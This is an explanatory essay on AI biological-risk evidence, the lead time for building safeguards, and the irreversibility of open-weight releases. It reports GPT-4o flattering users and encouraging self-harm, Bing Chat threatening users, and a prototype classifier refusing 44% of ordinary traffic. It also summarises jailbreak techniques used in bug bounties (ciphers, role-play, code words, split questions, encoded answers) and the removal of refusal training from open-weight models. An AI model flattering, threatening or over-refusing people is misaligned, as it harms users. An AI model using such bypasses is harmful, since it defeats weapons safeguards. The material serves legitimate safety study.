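Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

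The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure of success was completing the three central tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

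Very few people in either group succeeded, and the models made no clear difference:

| Share completing all three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The models may have helped with individual steps. In the cell task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people succeeded in the group with models than in the other group. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and participants with models came to see them as less useful over the weeks.

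Only nine people completed the main sequence, so the trial was bad at detecting moderate uplift. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect if the models doubled the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, which suggested that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely explanation is that the models helped modestly. They may not have helped at all, but they are unlikely to have more than tripled the chances of success.

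Participants in the trial were probably more successful than a real attacker would be, because they did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. But the results may also understate what the models could do, since participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

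The results still count against the assumption that high test scores translate directly into laboratory success. Most specialists had expected a much larger effect, and Righetti writes in his METR post that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's predictions. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. People on both sides of the debate can evidently learn from such trials, which is a reason to wait for them.

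Another experiment from the same period suggests that the practical work made the difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the Active Site trial. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so these novices were not getting the best out of them either.

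### Why the evidence arrives late

The models Active Site tested included Opus 4, which Anthropic had restricted in May 2025 because it could not rule out the danger. If Anthropic had waited for this trial before deciding on safeguards, it would have had to wait almost nine months, until February 2026, for a result compatible with both no uplift and a doubling of a novice's chances.

By that time, newer models had superseded Opus 4. The researchers had added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, the latter only four days before it ended. Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, counts four frontier model launches during those eight weeks. He says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, much of it spent designing tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing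 a model and releasing it.

Anthropic made the same complaint when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, especially because "more powerful models are available by the time" such trials are completed. The company said it was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those test results were not enough to show that the risk was high.

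Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act too. But the evidence was ambiguous. The company found that this uncertainty was a good enough reason to restrict its own models but made "a weak external case" for asking others to do the same. It cited this as one reason for separating the measures it would take on its own from those it recommended to the whole industry.

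New evidence in November 2026 made the original result of the Active Site trial look less reassuring. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection before assembling them. Choosing the pieces requires only a computer, so it is the kind of step where a language model should be most useful.

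The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them produced the correct DNA, so the difficulty seemed to be the manual work. But many participants had also requested wrong pieces, and 27 used a wrong combination in their final attempt. Another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them, or 41%, succeeded. This is roughly double the rate implied by the earlier count.

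Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models partly explains the low success rate. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions, so a new trial could find more uplift. That is plausible, but they based it on old conversations and the advice of newer models, without observing new participants in a laboratory. The 41% is also an upper estimate for one step of one task.

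SecureBio's scientists had already argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that inexperience offers less protection than many people think. They write that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices without AI kept the cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, which counts against them.

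Without a newer trial of similar size, people are still arguing about models from mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, relies on the Active Site results to describe uplift in the laboratory. Some developers still use much weaker evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3.

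Reflection concluded that neither model offered material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and included a significant outlier. A small sample leaves the size of an effect uncertain and cannot establish that there is none. Comparing two models also reveals little about how either compares with an internet search. Reflection says that laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

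Some of the delay is avoidable. In his METR post, Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quick tests measure anything important. Companies would rely on the quick tests between trials. Each trial could cover several models, since adding one costs little once the participants are in place. He thinks it may be tolerable to run a model at somewhat higher risk for a few months if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten its safeguards later. This reasoning does not apply when a company cannot reverse a release, or when the stakes are too high to accept even a few months of added risk.

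Righetti's proposal weakens the claim that developers have no choice but to act without good evidence. They could have paid for more trials sooner, and $1.9 million is a small sum for a leading AI company. But even with a trial every six months, the latest results would often predate the newest models. Trials of some dangers will also be much harder to run. A study of whether AI helps experts design new weapons would need scarce specialists, a way to measure success at something nobody has done before, and strict supervision.

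### How much proof is enough?

People who disagree about AI safeguards often agree on what the evidence shows but not on how much evidence should be required before acting. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, argued that there was little scientific evidence for the disasters it addressed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. That year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors also argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies.

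*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and argues that demanding too much evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies control much of the relevant information and don't have to publish what embarrasses them. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a system can run safely for years before it fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

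They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because Active Site's trial began with a demand for better evidence and gave both sides a reason to reconsider.

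The history also applies only partly to AI developers. Tobacco companies called for more research to avoid restrictions, whereas Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI restricted their own products while the research was incomplete. AI developers resemble tobacco companies more closely in their control of the evidence, as Ho and Berg found when they tried to check Anthropic's planning trial.

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. Limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents produce the missing evidence. If a company turns out to be harmless, it will have lost only the time it spent on paperwork.

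This distinction matters for developers' own safeguards, although the paper is about governments. Testing a model, monitoring its use and publishing the results resemble process rules, and a developer can justify them with little evidence of danger. A classifier that refuses a biologist's questions is closer to a substantive rule. Casper and colleagues give developers a good argument for monitoring early, but a much weaker one for blocking requests early.

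After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) rejected the idea that policymakers must wait for observed harms. It said they could also use modelling, simulation and the history of other industries, and noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great damage. This example has the same weakness as Google DeepMind's Manhattan Project example, because the prediction rests on well-tested physics. But the report mainly recommended transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. These are mostly process rules, so the thin evidence is less of a problem. Li Fei-Fei, one of the group's leaders, had also signed the 2024 call for a high standard of evidence, so the two positions may be closer than they seem.

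Critics of precaution reply that a standard low enough to allow action without proof will allow almost any action. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers quoted by Casper and colleagues, argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from AGI is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. If being unable to rule out a disaster is enough to justify a policy, a developer can justify opposite policies. For example, it cannot rule out that answering a virology question would help a terrorist, or that refusing to answer would delay a scientist trying to stop an epidemic.

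Casper and colleagues answer a related worry, that modest rules will lead to excessive ones. They say that disclosure requirements would lead to stricter regulation only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were necessary, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This argument is convincing for disclosure, but it does not help a developer defend a classifier, because a classifier begins refusing requests as soon as the company switches it on.

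To answer the critics, a developer needs a standard that requires more than bare possibility but less than proof. OpenAI's criteria partly provide one, since they require a plausible causal path to the harm and a capability that the company can measure. Many imaginable catastrophes would not meet this standard, but the biological safeguards of 2025 were defensible under it. Scores were rising, experts who had questioned the models were worried, and there was a known route from the capability to a disaster.

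Developers still need to decide which results would change their minds. Righetti urges companies to think in advance about which findings should trigger safeguards, and the 2025 trial makes this easier because it established how often novices succeed without AI. If a later trial found that models raised the success rate by, for example, 15 percentage points, that baseline would make the increase much easier to interpret. A company could also decide how low a result would have to be for it to relax its restrictions. It could require less evidence to start monitoring than to deny researchers legitimate help, since a mistake about monitoring usually does them less harm.

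## Why build safeguards before they are needed?

A working safeguard takes months or years to build, so a developer that has settled in advance which test results should trigger its safeguards could still be unprepared when those results appear. If this lead time is longer than the warning a developer is likely to get, the developer has to start building before it knows whether it needs the safeguard.

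Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 early and OpenAI tried out its biological safeguards on o3 partly to be ready in time and to get some practice first. That makes sense if safeguards are slow to build and using them reveals faults. Anthropic has published enough about one safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers, to check both claims.

### From prototype to production

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can train classifiers from a written set of rules. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. It might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without the usual training to refuse then writes example requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden. The examples are then translated and rephrased, and some are disguised using known jailbreaks.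 The developers train the classifiers, which are themselves language models, on these examples and ordinary harmless text.

In the original design, one classifier checked the user's request. Another estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, updating its estimate after each token (a word or part of a word), and stopped the answer if the estimate passed a set limit.

On 8 August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that the company would pay outsiders who found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* linked the rewards to the company's work on its next generation of safeguards.

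About 183 people actively took part in a two-month test of a prototype safeguard. They could earn up to $15,000 by finding a single technique that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues set many questions because a novice making a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. Nobody succeeded, though the researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying.

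But the prototype would have been useless as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat website. The trial also exposed two problems that a review of the classifiers alone would have missed. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged an answer. Others scored well by exploiting the automated grading, for example with very long answers.

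The researchers then expanded the list of permitted topics and retrained the classifiers, which reduced refusals to a practical level. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got answers to all eight questions, and one of them used a technique that Anthropic judged universal. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless code words for dangerous chemicals. Unlike a real attacker, participants could use an automated grader to check whether each answer was good enough.

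By May, the system had changed again. The version for Opus 4 covered biological weapons, used smaller classifiers and had to refuse fewer legitimate requests. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that this version might be less robust than the ones outsiders had attacked. Anthropic therefore tested it on a set of old attacks that had worked on an unprotected model. The new version blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the prototype.

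Anthropic ran another bug bounty, with the new classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), it ended on 18 May, four days before Opus 4 came out. The participants then started attacking Opus 4. The bounty and other tests found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had fixes for all of them.

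The earlier work had made repairs much faster. Anthropic could generate variations on a newly discovered attack, train a new classifier on them in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in another hour or two, although releasing it might take days. In one experiment, training on the first half of a record of attacks reduced the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic expected more fundamental weaknesses to take weeks or months to fix.

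*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses of that kind found in further testing. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it. The attacker could also have the model answer in a code that looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. Both tricks worked because separate classifiers examined the request and the answer.

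Such attacks also made the model less competent. On a set of hard science questions, one attack reduced Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The gap between those two results made the researchers worry that attackers could find other methods that impaired the model less.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both sides of the conversation, which roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses. Because this classifier took a lot of computation to run, they later put a check that needs much less in front of it. In the final version, the check is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity while it writes. If the probe flags a conversation, the larger classifier also checks it, and the system combines their scores. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that nobody found a universal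 jailbreak for this version in more than 1,700 hours.

That result is encouraging, but it does not show that the final version is more robust than the previous one. The testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final version and five in 569,000 on the previous version, too few to tell which is more robust. The previous version had also seemed free of universal jailbreaks until experts outside the bounty found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

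Anthropic therefore took at least nine months to get from its first bounty for these safeguards to a product, and the redesign took most of another year. Almost every round of testing found something the designers had not anticipated. This is good evidence for both claims about lead time, although it comes mainly from the company that made those claims.

### Security takes longer

Protecting a model's weights can take much longer than building a classifier. The usual scale for this comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed about thirty experts and defined five security levels according to the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

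| Level | Attackers | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login |
| SL2 | Outsiders using common methods | Good industry practice throughout the company, and a few controlled locations for the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Strict limits on who can use the weights and how, and two independent layers of security |
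| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when customers are using the model, and eight independent layers |

The security levels (SLs) match sets of measures to the attackers they would probably stop, but do not set a standard for how secure a company ought to be. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, and noted that no company states its level publicly.

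RAND expects the cost and effort to rise steeply from one security level to the next, and warns that some measures needed for SL5 "may require years to implement". In 2024 it judged that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the equipment needed did not exist, such as specialised hardware that would let customers use a model while keeping its weights secure. RAND also thought companies would probably need help from the national security community.

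Estimates of the time needed for SL5 are rough. IFP, a think tank, has called for a two-to-three-year national effort to make SL5 an option. A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that SL5 would take perhaps five years of research and development. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, began in March 2025 and is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

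The task force's draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), concentrates on the safeguards that take longest to put in place. A company would have to construct shielded buildings, vet staff rigorously, and obtain chips that protect a model's weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Chip makers take years to develop such features, so a customer has to influence the design long before it can buy the product. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add these safeguards at short notice. Thiergart and colleagues also do not know whether some problems, such as detecting hidden attacks in training data, can be solved reliably.

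Even on this schedule, SL5 might arrive late. The draft is intended mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before investing in the next. But if a company must move up several levels within a few years, RAND says it may need to start the slow measures early and work on them in parallel. This advice is more limited than telling companies to build everything at once, and it is sensible because advanced hardware does little to protect a model's weights if the company has lost track of its copies.

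Anthropic's security for Opus 4 was meant to protect against roughly the same attackers as SL3, and it too improved through testing. Outside auditors suggested important changes to the initial design. After the launch, Anthropic was still reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had implemented this standard by itself and at reasonable cost, but that stricter ones might be impossible without collective action. It quoted RAND's judgement on SL5 and cited the difficulty of the higher levels as one reason for rewriting its safety policy. A company that promises safeguards that take a long time to build may therefore change the promise as the deadline approaches, and starting early makes this less likely.

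### A worked example

The delays add up if a developer waits for confirmation before building a safeguard. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that it releases a model that has crossed a threshold, takes three months to confirm this, and then takes nine months to build the safeguard. It has no safeguard for a year. If it releases a new model every four months, it releases two more during that year, and a fourth is due just as the safeguard becomes ready.

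The table compares this developer with others that start earlier:

| Work starts | Safeguard ready | Exposed if the developer waits for confirmation | Exposed if it switches on as soon as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| On confirmation, three months after release | Month 12 | 12 months | 12 months |
| On release | Month 9 | 9 months | 9 months |
| Six months before release | Month 3 | 3 months | 3 months |
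| Nine months before release | On release | 3 months | None |

Nine months to build safeguards is close to the time between Anthropic's first bounty and the launch of Opus 4. A company that copied a published design might be faster, but three months for confirmation is optimistic. The results of the large laboratory trial of novices came out almost nine months after Opus 4 and were still inconclusive. If confirmation and building each took nine months, the slowest developer would be exposed for a year and a half.

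A developer that starts late can still avoid exposing the public for a year. It could delay release until the safeguard is ready, as most safety frameworks would require once it had confirmed the danger, but it would lose sales while it waited. It could also use a crude filter in the meantime, such as Anthropic's prototype, though this would refuse a large share of legitimate requests. Competition makes both options unattractive, so a company that expects to be tempted to release anyway has a further reason to start early.

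Most of the benefit in this example comes from building the safeguard early. A developer that has it ready at release but waits for confirmation before switching it on is exposed for three months instead of twelve. Switching it on immediately removes only those remaining three months.

### Building is not the same as switching on

Safeguards take time to develop, which is a strong reason to start building them early. But a company needs another reason to impose a safeguard on customers when the model they use may not require it. Anthropic's other reason was to get practice in refining its safeguards.

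Much of that work can happen before a safeguard affects any customer. For the classifiers, paid attackers found the software error and many of the successful jailbreaks, and the researchers measured the prototype's excessive refusals on a sample of traffic. Anthropic later tested the redesigned system on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In this test, which Cunningham and colleagues call a shadow deployment, the system scored conversations but its decisions did not take effect. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, so Anthropic learned how often the system would refuse people.

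Other problems appear only when a safeguard is in use. A shadow test does not show how customers react to refusals, how attackers change their methods once they are blocked, or whether the company can quickly exempt a legitimate vaccine laboratory. OpenAI's staff could hardly have improved their handling of suspicious accounts without real accounts to review, but they could have made much of that improvement by monitoring o3 without blocking any answers.

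A company could learn some of these things by switching a safeguard on for a small share of its traffic, but this would offer almost no protection. At the rate in Anthropic's shadow test, a safeguard covering 1% of ten million conversations would block about 50, enough for staff to look for common false positives and clumsy procedures and talk to the people affected. But if the ten million conversations included one serious attack, there would be only a 1% chance that it fell within the trial. An attacker who met a refusal could also keep opening accounts until one was outside the trial.

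A safeguard kept in reserve can go out of date as attackers develop new methods and developers release new models. Anthropic could move its early classifiers between models fairly easily, but the newer probe depends on the internal activity of the model it protects, so the company has to prepare one for each model. A team may also never quite finish a safeguard that nobody plans to use. Anthropic says that making safeguards a condition of launch pushed the company to make faster progress.

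Both problems have less burdensome solutions than full activation. A company could require its teams to show, before every launch, that they can switch on a tested safeguard within a few days. For security, the SL5 Task Force similarly aims to let a company reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is still longer than the gap between models in the worked example, so the company would also have to decide early to activate SL5 security.

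Practice is therefore a good reason to run shadow tests and limited trials, and to monitor a model that is below the threshold, as OpenAI did with o3. It is a weaker reason to block everyone's requests. The main reason to fully activate safeguards on Opus 4 was that Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous, and the early work mattered because it meant the company had safeguards ready to activate.

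### Preparing for the wrong threat

The earlier a developer starts, the less it knows about the danger it is preparing for. Anthropic designed its safeguards for Opus 4 on the assumption that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledged that the safeguards offered less protection if a small amount of help was enough, or if someone tried to make a weapon by a route it had not focused on. Sharma and colleagues had tested the prototype only as a chatbot with a fixed set of questions, but by 2026 models were doing long tasks with other software.

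Classifiers are fairly easy to redirect. The system that the public attacked in February 2025 was built to block help with chemical weapons, and three months later Anthropic used the same method for biological weapons. It had to write a new list of forbidden topics and generate new examples, but it could keep the training method, the bounty programme and much of what it had learned about jailbreaks. Even if the chemical threat had turned out to be unimportant, most of the work would still have been useful.

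A company cannot easily redesign a secure building. Thiergart and colleagues write that the construction requirements depend on whether the company wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

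The need to start early is therefore most urgent for the safeguards on which experts agree least. A developer can reduce the risk of a costly mistake by starting with measures that help against many kinds of attacker, such as limiting who can use the weights and monitoring every copy. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that such basic measures are valuable. For the slower projects, the developer can commission designs and negotiate with chip makers years in advance, and put off the most expensive construction until it has a better idea of what it is defending against.

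## What cannot be undone once model weights are out?

A developer can add a safeguard late to a model on its own servers, but not to a copy on someone else's computer. Once outsiders have the weights, the developer cannot recall the model, see how people use it or fix faults discovered later in their copies. Hardly anyone disputes these limits, which follow from how the technology works, but people disagree about how much they should count against releasing a particular model. That depends on what attackers can already download and how soon a rival will publish something equivalent.

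### Hosted and downloaded models

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched back to the previous version. It can't replace every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports more than three million downloads of that model a month. OpenAI could stop offering the weights, but existing copies would still work and their owners could share them.

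Many of the safeguards developers rely on are separate from the model. Classifiers are extra software, so someone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Monitoring and account bans work only while the developer controls access. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights.

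The main safeguard left is the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests, and people can remove that too. OpenAI's researchers trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as before. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered to disable safeguards. They write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point journal on terrorism, describes a pilot study that found almost no guardrails left in such altered models.

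People can often get past an open-weight model's safeguards without altering the model. AISI's testers met few refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and got around them with very little effort. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In simulated tests, simple techniques defeated its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding is consistent with AISI's.

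A developer that releases a model's weights cannot observe most of what people do with the model, and cannot mitigate the harms it hears about. Limited observation also makes evidence of harm hard to interpret. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that more than a month after Z.ai released that model, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to it. This is mildly reassuring, but attackers rarely announce which model they used, and Z.ai has no logs of what people do with their own copies. Other harms are easier to see. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

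Patching a hosted model does not take back instructions that someone has already received, so its mistakes cannot be fully undone either. A released model can also become less dangerous over time. A model that is good at exploiting today's software flaws will be less useful to criminals once people have fixed those flaws. There is no equally quick way to make people resistant to a known virus, so a model released by mistake could stay dangerous for much longer in biology.

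### OpenAI's worst-case test

On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company would delay an open-weight model planned for the following week. He said it needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2. It published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August.

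Companies had usually tested open-weight models by checking how often they refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures the released version, which a determined attacker would change. They therefore simulated an attack by a technically skilled group with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, which could train an existing model further but could not build one like it from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they removed the model's refusals and then tried to make it as good as possible at hacking and at dangerous tasks in biology.

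The usual check, testing only the released model, is inadequate because it doesn't show what an attacker could get from the model by altering it. On a biology test that required long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts.

On most other measures the altered model was less impressive. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, but it scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests and was worse at hacking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. On separate tests run with SecureBio, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

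OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also found that on most of the biology tests, another model already available for download scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and say their findings contributed to the decision to go ahead.

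This was a much better test than counting refusals, but the margin was narrow for a decision that OpenAI could not reverse. The altered model was roughly level with o3, and in July OpenAI had described its models before ChatGPT agent as "on the cusp" of the High threshold. The test also measured only what OpenAI could get the model to do in the summer of 2025, and people will keep finding better ways to train and equip the same weights for years. If OpenAI had been slightly wrong about a hosted model, it could have added safeguards the next month. For gpt-oss, it needed a margin large enough to cover later improvements too, which is hard to estimate.

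### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Since people can strip out refusals, some developers try to prevent a model from learning dangerous skills. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 23 October 2026. It published the weights on 4 November.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training on practical tasks. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed this extra training was steadily making the model better at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through its general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks, so it removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

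To measure the effect, Moonshot used an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A model had three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
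| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model can still exploit most of the flaws in the test. These scores also don't measure how much skill an attacker could add to the model Moonshot released by training it further, which is the question OpenAI asked about gpt-oss.

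Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, since few developers have shown what such a step achieves. The result suggests that filtering offers weak protection when the dangerous skill is close to a useful one. Someone who can repair programs already knows much of what an attacker needs.

Filtering has had mixed results in biology as well. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which removing biological material before training greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous topics. Removing a whole field of science seems to be a fairly durable safeguard, but removing a narrow topic, or trying to filter out a tendency such as rudeness, does not. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

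OpenAI had less success when it filtered dangerous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general capabilities but no such reduction in its training data. The two did about equally well in biology, so cutting the data had no substantial effect. This does not contradict the better results, because halving a collection still leaves plenty to learn from, but developers cannot assume filtering has worked without testing it.

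Filtering also has to start very early. A company may not learn that its filter was too weak until the end of a long training run, when fixing it means training the model again. Users can still give the finished model the documents that were filtered out of its training data. For a model near a dangerous threshold, filtering is worth doing but is not enough to make an irreversible release safe.

### Theft

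A thief who copies the weights gets past every deployment safeguard at once, like someone who downloads an open-weight model. Theft can be more dangerous than release in one respect, because a company chooses which models to publish and may test or filter them first, whereas a thief would probably want the model that the company considered too dangerous to publish. But a thief may keep the weights secret, so fewer people would have them.

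The developer's main advantage is that a large model's weights take up a lot of space. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A thousand-word answer that a model writes for a customer takes up about six kilobytes, so a two-terabyte model is as large as about 330 million such answers.

Anthropic limited outbound data for Opus 4 to slow any theft of the model's weights and allow more time to catch the thief. Copying two terabytes would take about 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough that even an intruder with extensive control of its systems would struggle to finish before being caught. To set the limits, it also had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which made suspicious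 transfers easier to spot.

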